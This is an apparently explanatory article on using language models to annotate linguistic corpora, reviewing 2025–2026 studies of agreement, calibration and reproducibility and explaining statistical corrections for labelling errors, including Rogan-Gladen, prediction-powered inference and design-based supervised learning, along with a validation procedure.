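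A validator can confirm that a word exists, but not that it is the right word in context. A model that mistook "feet" for "vessel" would pass, since both are in the dictionary. The dictionary also has gaps. It lacks the spelling "mann" ("man"), which the gold standard uses, so a model that gives the expected answer has to try again. Even so, the method would suit other tasks with a long but fixed list of labels, such as choosing PropBank verb senses for an AMR graph.

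### Repeated runs and stated confidence

Linguists who publish a model's labels want others to be able to reproduce them. Tichý and colleagues reran several models on the "like" and spelling tasks and found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Kimi K3 gave more consistent results across runs than the GLM models or Qwen3.8-27B.

Setting the temperature to zero to reduce randomness makes labels more stable for only some models. On the "like" task, agreement between DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs was only 0.77 to 0.80 (kappa) at every setting from 0 to 1, and its accuracy was slightly better at 1 than at 0. Morin and Marttinen Larsson, who left GPT-5 at its default of 1, cite a study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs at zero.

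High temperatures did more harm. At 1.5, both DeepSeek runs failed completely and 28 of GLM-5.1's 345 answers were unusable, largely because the models could no longer produce the required format. The default settings were reasonably safe for all three models tested, though not always the best. Since no setting guarantees identical labels, researchers should publish their labels along with the prompt and exact model version.

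It would also help to know which labels to doubt. The Charles University software prompts the model to rate its confidence in each answer and compares these ratings with its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Tichý and colleagues show one well-calibrated run, in which low confidence pointed to the problematic items, and one overconfident run, in which the ratings did not help identify them. Hartmann declined to compare people's uncertainty with that of models because, in Hartmann's view, current models don't truly have any. That seems too sweeping given the well-calibrated run, but the overconfident run shows why linguists have to test the confidence ratings before relying on them.

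A model's confidence ratings can show which answers to check only if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are the same for right and wrong answers.

### Visible cues and inferences in Mandarin stories

So far the best models have scored above 90% on every task. A study of spoken Mandarin shows more clearly what makes a label difficult, because the same annotators and models applied both easy and hard labels to the same texts. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used stories that children and adults told from a series of six pictures. In one story, a dog chases a mouse and runs into a tree, a boy rescues his balloon from the tree, and the dog steals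 the boy's sausages.

The annotator records which of 17 story elements the speaker mentioned, such as the time, or the goal, attempt and outcome of each episode. Over 64 stories, two trained people agreed at a kappa of 0.872. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them at 0.794. Three other models scored between 0.530 and 0.751, with the smallest one last. Agreement depended heavily on the element:

| Element | Two people | DeepSeek-R1 and people | Qwen3-Max and people |
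|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Outcome | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Goal | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Event that starts the episode | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Attempt | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Time is easy to label because speakers use set phrases such as "one day", and outcomes are easy because Mandarin often marks a completed action with the particle "le". Goals and attempts are harder to tell apart because they can involve the same dog, sausages and verb, and differ only in whether the dog wants to eat or has started trying. When a child said that the boy "wanted to reach for the balloon", Qwen3-Max marked both a goal and an attempt, treating "reach" as an attempt even though "wanted" makes it only a goal.

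To identify the event that starts an episode, an annotator must infer what a character knows. For example, the episode in which a dog steals sausages starts when the dog notices them. Qwen3-Max marked the start at an earlier sentence that only described a child carrying the sausages.

Explicit cues helped in the English studies as well. In the sample that Morin and Marttinen Larsson checked, GPT-5 correctly labelled all 246 examples in which "consider" was used with "as", where the word "as" itself indicates the right label. With "like", the models mostly made mistakes about where a clause began or ended, in transcripts with irregular punctuation and people talking over each other.

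One model can do worse than others on a label that seems easy. DeepSeek-R1's agreement with people on the location of the story was only 0.56, while the other three models reached at least 0.79.

Models also did worse on young adults' stories than on children's, though people found the young adults' slightly easier. In the guidelines and most children's stories, the dog sees the sausages. One young adult said that it "smelled" them, and the smallest model labelled this as the boy getting his balloon back. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer language makes annotation harder for models. This is plausible, but the sample included only three young adults.

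DeepSeek-R1 then labelled all 414 stories in the collection, and people checked the results. The work took 24 hours, compared with an estimated 69 without the model. The paper doesn't report how accurate the labels were after checking, so it is unclear whether the checkers caught the confusions between goals and attempts.

### Opinions in TED talks

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) chose a task on which they expected people to disagree. They used a theory of evaluative language that separates Affect (emotions), Judgement (of people and their behaviour) and Appreciation (of things and events). Twenty-four linguistics students decided whether each sentence in a set of TED talks was evaluative and, if so, which categories applied. Three open models, none among the strongest, did the same task as the students. A senior researcher labelled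 440 of the sentences as the gold standard.

The scores are averages of Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two annotators:

| Comparison | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B and senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
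| Llama 3.3 70B and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models' labels were closer to the senior researcher's than the students' were on all three categories, but every score in the table is low. The data can't show that a carefully designed model can reach the level of a senior researcher, as Imamovic and colleagues claim, because no second expert labelled the sentences and so nobody knows how closely two experts would agree.

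Their best-known figure, an F1 of 0.77, also needs careful interpretation. It comes from a version of Qwen that they fine-tuned to find evaluative sentences, and Qwen had scored 0.69 before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Qwen on the three categories, its F1 for Affect fell from 0.74 to 0.17. They had at most 264 sentences for training, which is very few for overlapping categories like these.

Some of the disagreement arose because the students labelled whole sentences. One speaker said that "the biologists get furious with me" because there is absolutely no evidence of life beyond Earth. One student labelled the fury as Affect, and the other labelled the claim about evidence as Judgement and Appreciation. Annotators couldn't have picked different parts of the sentence in the "they" and "like" studies, where the word to label was marked. Imamovic and colleagues now recommend that annotators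 mark the expression they are labelling.

Marking the words wouldn't settle every case. Two students agreed that "I think it's been a weird 100 years" was evaluative, but one chose Appreciation, because years are things, and the other chose Judgement, perhaps because "weird" usually describes people. Such cases are difficult because one sentence can plausibly belong to two of the three categories. The number of categories is not the problem, since models could handle 139 tags in the old letters.

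### When experts draw the line in different places

Technical terms can be just as hard to agree on. In *Beyond frequency measures* (Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn, 2026), experts and models sorted terms from astrophysics and language technology into three groups: those that didn't belong to the field, those whose meaning had stayed the same, and those whose meaning had changed since 2010. "Language model", for example, used to mean a table of statistics about word sequences and now usually means a system that generates text.

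GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B agreed with the main expert at kappas between 0.31 and 0.48. These models were small or old, but better ones might not have scored much higher. In a follow-up on language technology, eight experts agreed with one another at an average kappa of only 0.31. The follow-up used stricter guidelines and fewer terms, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the task was clearly no easier for people than for the models.

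Experts can disagree about whether a term's meaning has changed. Liu and colleagues count "machine learning" in astrophysics as a change, because astronomers now use the term routinely and for more purposes. Another expert could reasonably say that its meaning is the same and it has only become more popular. An annotator can't settle this from any single example in the corpus, but can usually label a particular "they" from its context.

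Models also differed in how readily they labelled a term as changed. In astrophysics, GPT-4.1 mini recognised 84% of the terms that the expert considered changed, but matched the expert on only 52% of terms overall, so it must have misjudged many of the others. Qwen3-32B matched the expert on 67% of terms overall, but recognised fewer than half of the changed ones. A historian of science could get quite different lists of changed terms by switching models.

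Newer models still have this kind of difficulty. *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026) compares the labels that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning turned off, gave to sentences from public debate. The models agreed at a kappa of 0.63 on whether a statement was positive or negative, and 0.53 on how certain the speaker sounded. Deciding whether "I think" is a hedge or a habit of speech requires judging the speaker's intention, which the wording may not reveal. Two people are now labelling about 400 of the sentences. Without their labels, the figures can't show which model is better, but if each sentence has one right label, about a quarter of the sentences have a wrong label from at least one model.

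## How annotation errors change research results, and how to check for them

Linguists usually count labels, compare the counts between periods or groups of speakers, and draw a conclusion about the language. Labelling errors carry over into the counts, and their effect on the conclusion depends as much on their distribution as on their number.

### A change that never happened

Suppose a linguist retrieves 10,000 examples from recent texts and 10,000 from older ones, and 2% of each set contain the construction she is studying. In the recent set, the model correctly labels 95% of the examples that contain the construction and 95% of those that don't. Older spelling and word order make the model slightly less accurate, so in the older set it correctly labels only 90% of the examples without the construction.

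| | Recent texts | Older texts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with the construction | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled positive | 190 | 190 |
| Other examples labelled positive by mistake | 490 | 980 |
| All positive labels | 680 (6.8%) | 1,170 (11.7%) |
| Share of positive labels that are right | 28% | 16% |

The researcher would report that the construction had become much rarer, although its frequency never changed. This false decline would pass a significance test, because the difference is about 12 times its standard error. A larger corpus would make the false result look more certain.

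The problem comes from the 98% of examples that lack the construction, where even a low error rate can produce more false positives than there are real cases. A model that is right 99% of the time on both classes would still label 3.0% of the recent examples positive, and a third of those labels would be wrong. If half of all examples contained the construction, false positives and misses would cancel out in the total count.

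Errors can also hide a real change. If the construction doubles from 2% to 4% and the model is right 95% of the time throughout, the observed rate rises only from 6.8% to 8.6%, an increase of about a quarter. So it was important that GPT-5's errors with "consider" did not cluster in time.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the linguist knows how often the model errs on each class, she can work backwards to the true rate. Sensitivity, q<sub>1</sub>, is the share of real cases that the model labels positive (another name for recall). Specificity, q<sub>0</sub>, is the share of other examples that it labels negative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The observed rate p is made up of real cases found and other examples mislabelled, so if θ is the true rate,

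p = q<sub>1</sub>θ + (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) ÷ (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>0</sub> − 1).

For the recent texts, this is (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.90, or 2%. For the older texts, it is (0.117 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.85, also 2%, so the false change disappears.

The correction works here only because it uses separate error rates for each period. If the linguist measured them on recent texts and used them for both periods, she would get 7.4% for the older texts, and the construction would still seem to have declined. Researchers sometimes have to apply error rates to a type of data on which they were not measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On 164 hand-checked pairs, its sensitivity was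 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the researchers used these figures to correct the rates in 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, a type missing from the hand-checked set. The researchers assumed that the same error rates applied to them, which they call plausible but untested.

The error rates are also estimates, and for a rare construction, small mistakes in them greatly change the corrected rate. If the true specificity is 95% but the linguist's sample gives 94%, her corrected rate for the recent texts is 0.9%. If the sample gives 96%, the corrected rate is 3.1%. To know the specificity to within one percentage point, she would need to hand-label about 1,800 examples that lack the construction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small. With sensitivity and specificity both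 at 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

A confidence interval for the corrected rate must therefore include the uncertainty in the error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating it. The interval may be too wide to be useful. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two experimental conditions separately, as one should, and the interval for the difference between them ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

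### Prediction-powered inference

A linguist who has hand-labelled a random sample can also correct the total directly. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a general method, which is very simple when the aim is to estimate a rate. The model labels the whole corpus. An expert labels a random sample, and the model labels that sample too. The difference between the two on the sample shows how far the model's rate is off, and the researcher subtracts it:

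estimate = model's rate in the corpus − (model's rate in the sample − expert's rate in the sample).

Suppose the model labels 30% of 10,000 examples positive. In a separate random sample of 500, it labels 155 positive and the expert labels 130, so it overshoots by 5 points and the estimate is 25%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(V<sub>d</sub> ÷ n + V<sub>m</sub> ÷ N),

where V<sub>d</sub> is the variance of the differences between model and expert, V<sub>m</sub> is the variance of the model's labels, n is the size of the sample and N the size of the corpus. If the 155 include 35 false positives and the model missed 10 real cases, the margin is 2.7 points. The expert's 500 labels alone would give a margin of 3.8 points. To match 2.7 without the model, she would have to label about 980 examples.

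The method assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. It does assume that the sample and the corpus come from the same population, so a sample of newspapers can't correct the labels for private letters. It also assumes that the model is independent of the sample. If a linguist uses the 500 examples to improve her prompt and then uses them again for the correction, she breaks this assumption, because her prompt will fit those examples better than the rest of the corpus.

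Adding labels from a poor enough model makes the estimate less precise. For the 2% construction in the recent texts, 500 expert labels alone give a margin of 1.2 points. Adding the model's labels widens it to 2.0, because the model's false positives vary more than the thing being measured. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to choose a weight for the model's labels, which can be zero if they don't help. In this example the best weight is about a quarter, and the model's 10,000 labels then reduce the margin from 1.2 points to 1.1.

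### Design-based supervised learning

Linguists often want a regression rather than a single rate, for example to find out whether a text's date still predicts the construction once genre has been taken into account. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It has five steps:

1. A language model labels every example.
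2. An expert labels a random sample. The researcher decides each example's chance of selection and records it.
3. A small statistical model learns from the sample to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other information, such as the date. It can learn, for instance, that the language model's positive labels are less trustworthy in older texts. To avoid testing it on its own training data, the researcher divides the examples into groups and makes the predictions for each group with a model trained on the others.
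4. Every example gets a corrected value.
5. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected values.

For an example that the expert has not labelled, the corrected value is just the prediction, g. For one that she has labelled, it is

g + (Y − g) ÷ π,

where Y is her label (1 or 0) and π is the example's chance of selection. Suppose she labels 5% of the corpus. Where the prediction is 0.9 and she answers "yes", the corrected value is 0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 0.05, or 2.9. Where she answers "no", it is 0.9 − 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or −17.1. These are absurd as labels, but each checked example stands in for 20 examples like it, so its error has to count 20 times. Averaged over the corpus, the corrections cancel the bias in the predictions, however bad the predictions are.

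The main assumption is that every example had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The chances don't have to be equal, so a linguist can check more of the older texts. She needs the complete corpus before she starts, and the expert's labels have to be right. The 2023 version also works only when the labels are the outcome variable in the regression, so it would not correct a study in which the model labels subjects as animate or inanimate and the linguist uses those labels to predict word order.

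Egami and colleagues first simulated an analysis using uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then estimated how common each category was in 17 real datasets, using labels from an older model, Flan-UL2, plus 100 expert labels. On a misinformation dataset, the model was 78% accurate and its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points. The correction removed this bias, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxic language dataset, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the expert labels alone. The correction therefore protects against an inaccurate model's errors, but it greatly reduces the expert labelling needed only when the model is accurate.

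### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Another linguist with the same corpus might choose a different model or word the prompt differently. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such choices change a conclusion. The study had 18 models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets, with five to seven prompts per task. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing.

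The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one on whether there was a significant difference, or on the direction of that difference.

| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
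|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first percentage column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they showed one. The overall risk weights the two kinds equally. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

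A researcher could usually get the result they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures only to about 70% and 68%, and a reviewer would consider any of those choices reasonable.

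High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not eliminate it. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was highest when the p-value was close to 0.05, where it approached 70%. Wrong conclusions were no less likely on tasks where people agreed with each other.

Some of this would happen with human annotators too. A difference that is barely significant with one person's labels may well not be significant with another's, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human-based result is also an estimate. The models they tested are also old, and they limited answers to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The best models now label some linguistic categories with 98% or 99% accuracy and would presumably change fewer conclusions, though nobody seems to have repeated the study with linguistic data.

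Baumann and colleagues also tried several remedies, and found that using 100 human labels without a model produced false differences only about 10% of the time. But random labels did so only 8% of the time, so a low rate may only mean that a method rarely finds any differences, true or false. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. In some datasets, however, those 1,000 labels covered as much as 70% of the texts, so they were almost certain to resemble the full set of human labels used as the reference. In a corpus of 100,000 lines, they would cover only 1%.

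Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false differences, but they also missed more of the real ones than uncorrected labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Linguists who correct their estimates should therefore expect to find fewer effects, and they need a larger expert-labeled sample to detect small ones.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

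The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla label 100 sentences. With Anna left out, the model agrees better with Ben and Carla on 10 sentences, Anna agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Anna on 85% of the sentences, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 90%.

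Anna scores slightly higher than the model, but the model is much cheaper, so the test subtracts an allowance, called epsilon, from her score. Calderon and colleagues suggest an epsilon of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained students and 0.1 for online workers. The model beats Anna if its 85% is significantly higher than her reduced score. With an epsilon of 0.2, her 90% becomes 70%, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the model beats her. With 0.1, her score becomes 80% and the p-value is about 0.16, so it doesn't. The researcher repeats this for Ben and Carla, adjusts for running three tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

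A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than every expert in the group. The test is a reasonable way to choose an annotator, but passing it is not good evidence that a research result is correct. Baumann and colleagues found that models that passed could still lead to wrong conclusions.

Rare labels are a more serious problem for linguists. Suppose 2 of the 100 sentences contain the construction and all three annotators spot both. A program that labels every sentence negative ties with each annotator on 98 sentences and loses on 2, so it passes easily. Something similar happened in one of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, where annotators rated the factual consistency of summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B did best on that dataset because it gave the top score nearly as often as the annotators did, even though its ratings had a correlation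 of only 0.12 with theirs. The researchers suggest giving rare labels more weight, and linguists should do so.

At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets with some prompt. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, the models passed for color features but struggled with shape. A model that passes for one grammatical category may fail for another, so each category needs its own test.

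Many linguistic projects have only one expert. For these, Calderon and colleagues recommend recruiting less experienced annotators and testing whether they or the model agree better with the expert. The result depends heavily on who the recruits are, because a model can easily outperform careless students. Readers therefore need to know who the recruits were and how well they agreed with each other.

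### Texts that divide models and experts

These methods treat the expert's label as the truth, but experts also disagree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reported that models tend to disagree with an expert on the same texts that experts disagree about among themselves. The three, all doctoral students, labeled texts from 14 political science studies, and 13 models did the same with identical instructions. The models matched one student's label 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the group of studies, when the other two students agreed with each other, but only about 65% of the time when those two disagreed.

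To see whether expertise made a difference, they recruited two specialists for one task and three for another. Each specialist labelled the ten texts on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second, which is not far above chance with only two labels to choose from. But the sample is very small, and political categories such as "climate security" are vaguer than most grammatical ones.

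Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the guidelines for one task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their own agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Most of the recent models improved too, though two small older ones got worse.

Disagreement between models is thus an easy way to find gaps in a set of guidelines. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Six models labelled 6,595 utterances using an early draft of the guidelines. Experts then labelled some of the most disputed utterances and gave their reasons, which a model used along with the labels to revise the guidelines. This process was shorter than the six months the experts had spent refining another version, and models matched the experts' labels more often with the resulting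 guidelines (64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8%). Neither figure is good enough for research.

Checking only the examples on which models disagree would badly distort an estimate of a model's accuracy. Suppose three models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 examples, and the chosen model is wrong on 40% of those and 3% of the rest. It makes 400 errors on the disputed examples and 270 on the others, so its overall error rate is 6.7%. A linguist who checks only the disputed examples will put the error rate at 40% and miss the 270 errors that all three models share. Shared errors do occur in practice, since three 2026 models mostly agreed with labels that speakers had rejected on the English minimal pairs in BLiMP.

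A researcher can check a larger share of the disputed examples, as long as she also checks some of the others and weights the results. If she checks half of the disputed examples and 5% of the rest, each checked example counts twice in the first group and 20 times in the second. Design-based supervised learning does this weighting automatically.

Some examples will remain ambiguous under any guidelines. Nakamura and colleagues suggest accounting for these by reporting a category's frequency as a range. If 2,500 examples out of 10,000 clearly belong to a category and 800 could go either way, its frequency is between 25% and 33%. If two periods both have ranges this wide, a 3-point difference between them doesn't show that the frequency changed.

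### A validation procedure for a corpus study

The linguist studying the 2% construction could have avoided her false result with about 1,200 expert labels. The procedure below uses her study as an example but would suit most studies that compare groups of texts.

1. Write the guidelines and try them on a development sample. Run two or three models on it, have an expert label the disputed examples and give reasons, and revise. Then fix the guidelines, model, prompt and statistical test, ideally in a public registration, before labelling the corpus. Anyone who keeps adjusting the prompt after seeing the result can get almost any result.

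2. Label the whole corpus. Record the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the date, along with every other combination tried. Keep the labels themselves, since a second run may not reproduce them.

3. Draw a new sample that nobody has used to develop the prompt. A high score on a published benchmark is no substitute, because the texts differ and the model may have seen the answers in training. Stratify the sample by the variable of interest and by the model's label. Here that means 300 positive and 300 negative labels from each period. A simple random sample of 600 recent examples would contain only about 12 with the construction.

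4. Have an expert label the sample without seeing the model's labels, which might sway her. A second expert should label part of it, to show how far the first one's labels can be trusted. At ten seconds each, 1,200 labels take less than three and a half hours, though difficult categories will take much longer.

5. Calculate the error rates separately for each category and each group. In the recent texts, the expert should find that about 28% of the positive labels are right, and in the older texts about 16%. A single accuracy figure for both periods would hide this difference, which is the source of the false result.

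6. Correct the estimates. The recent rate becomes 28% of 6.8% and the older rate 16% of 11.7%, or about 1.9% each, and the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 points. To this the linguist has to add the cases that the model missed. She will probably find none among her 300 negative labels from each period, but that only shows that fewer than about 1% of them are wrong, which still leaves room for some 90 missed cases per period. Checking more negatives is the only way to narrow this down. For the positives, she could simply check all 1,850 and remove the false ones. If the study needs a regression, design-based supervised learning can use the same sample, because she knows each example's chance of selection.

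7. Repeat the analysis with a second model, and report the uncorrected and corrected results for both. If the corrected results still disagree, the expert sample is probably too small to settle the question.
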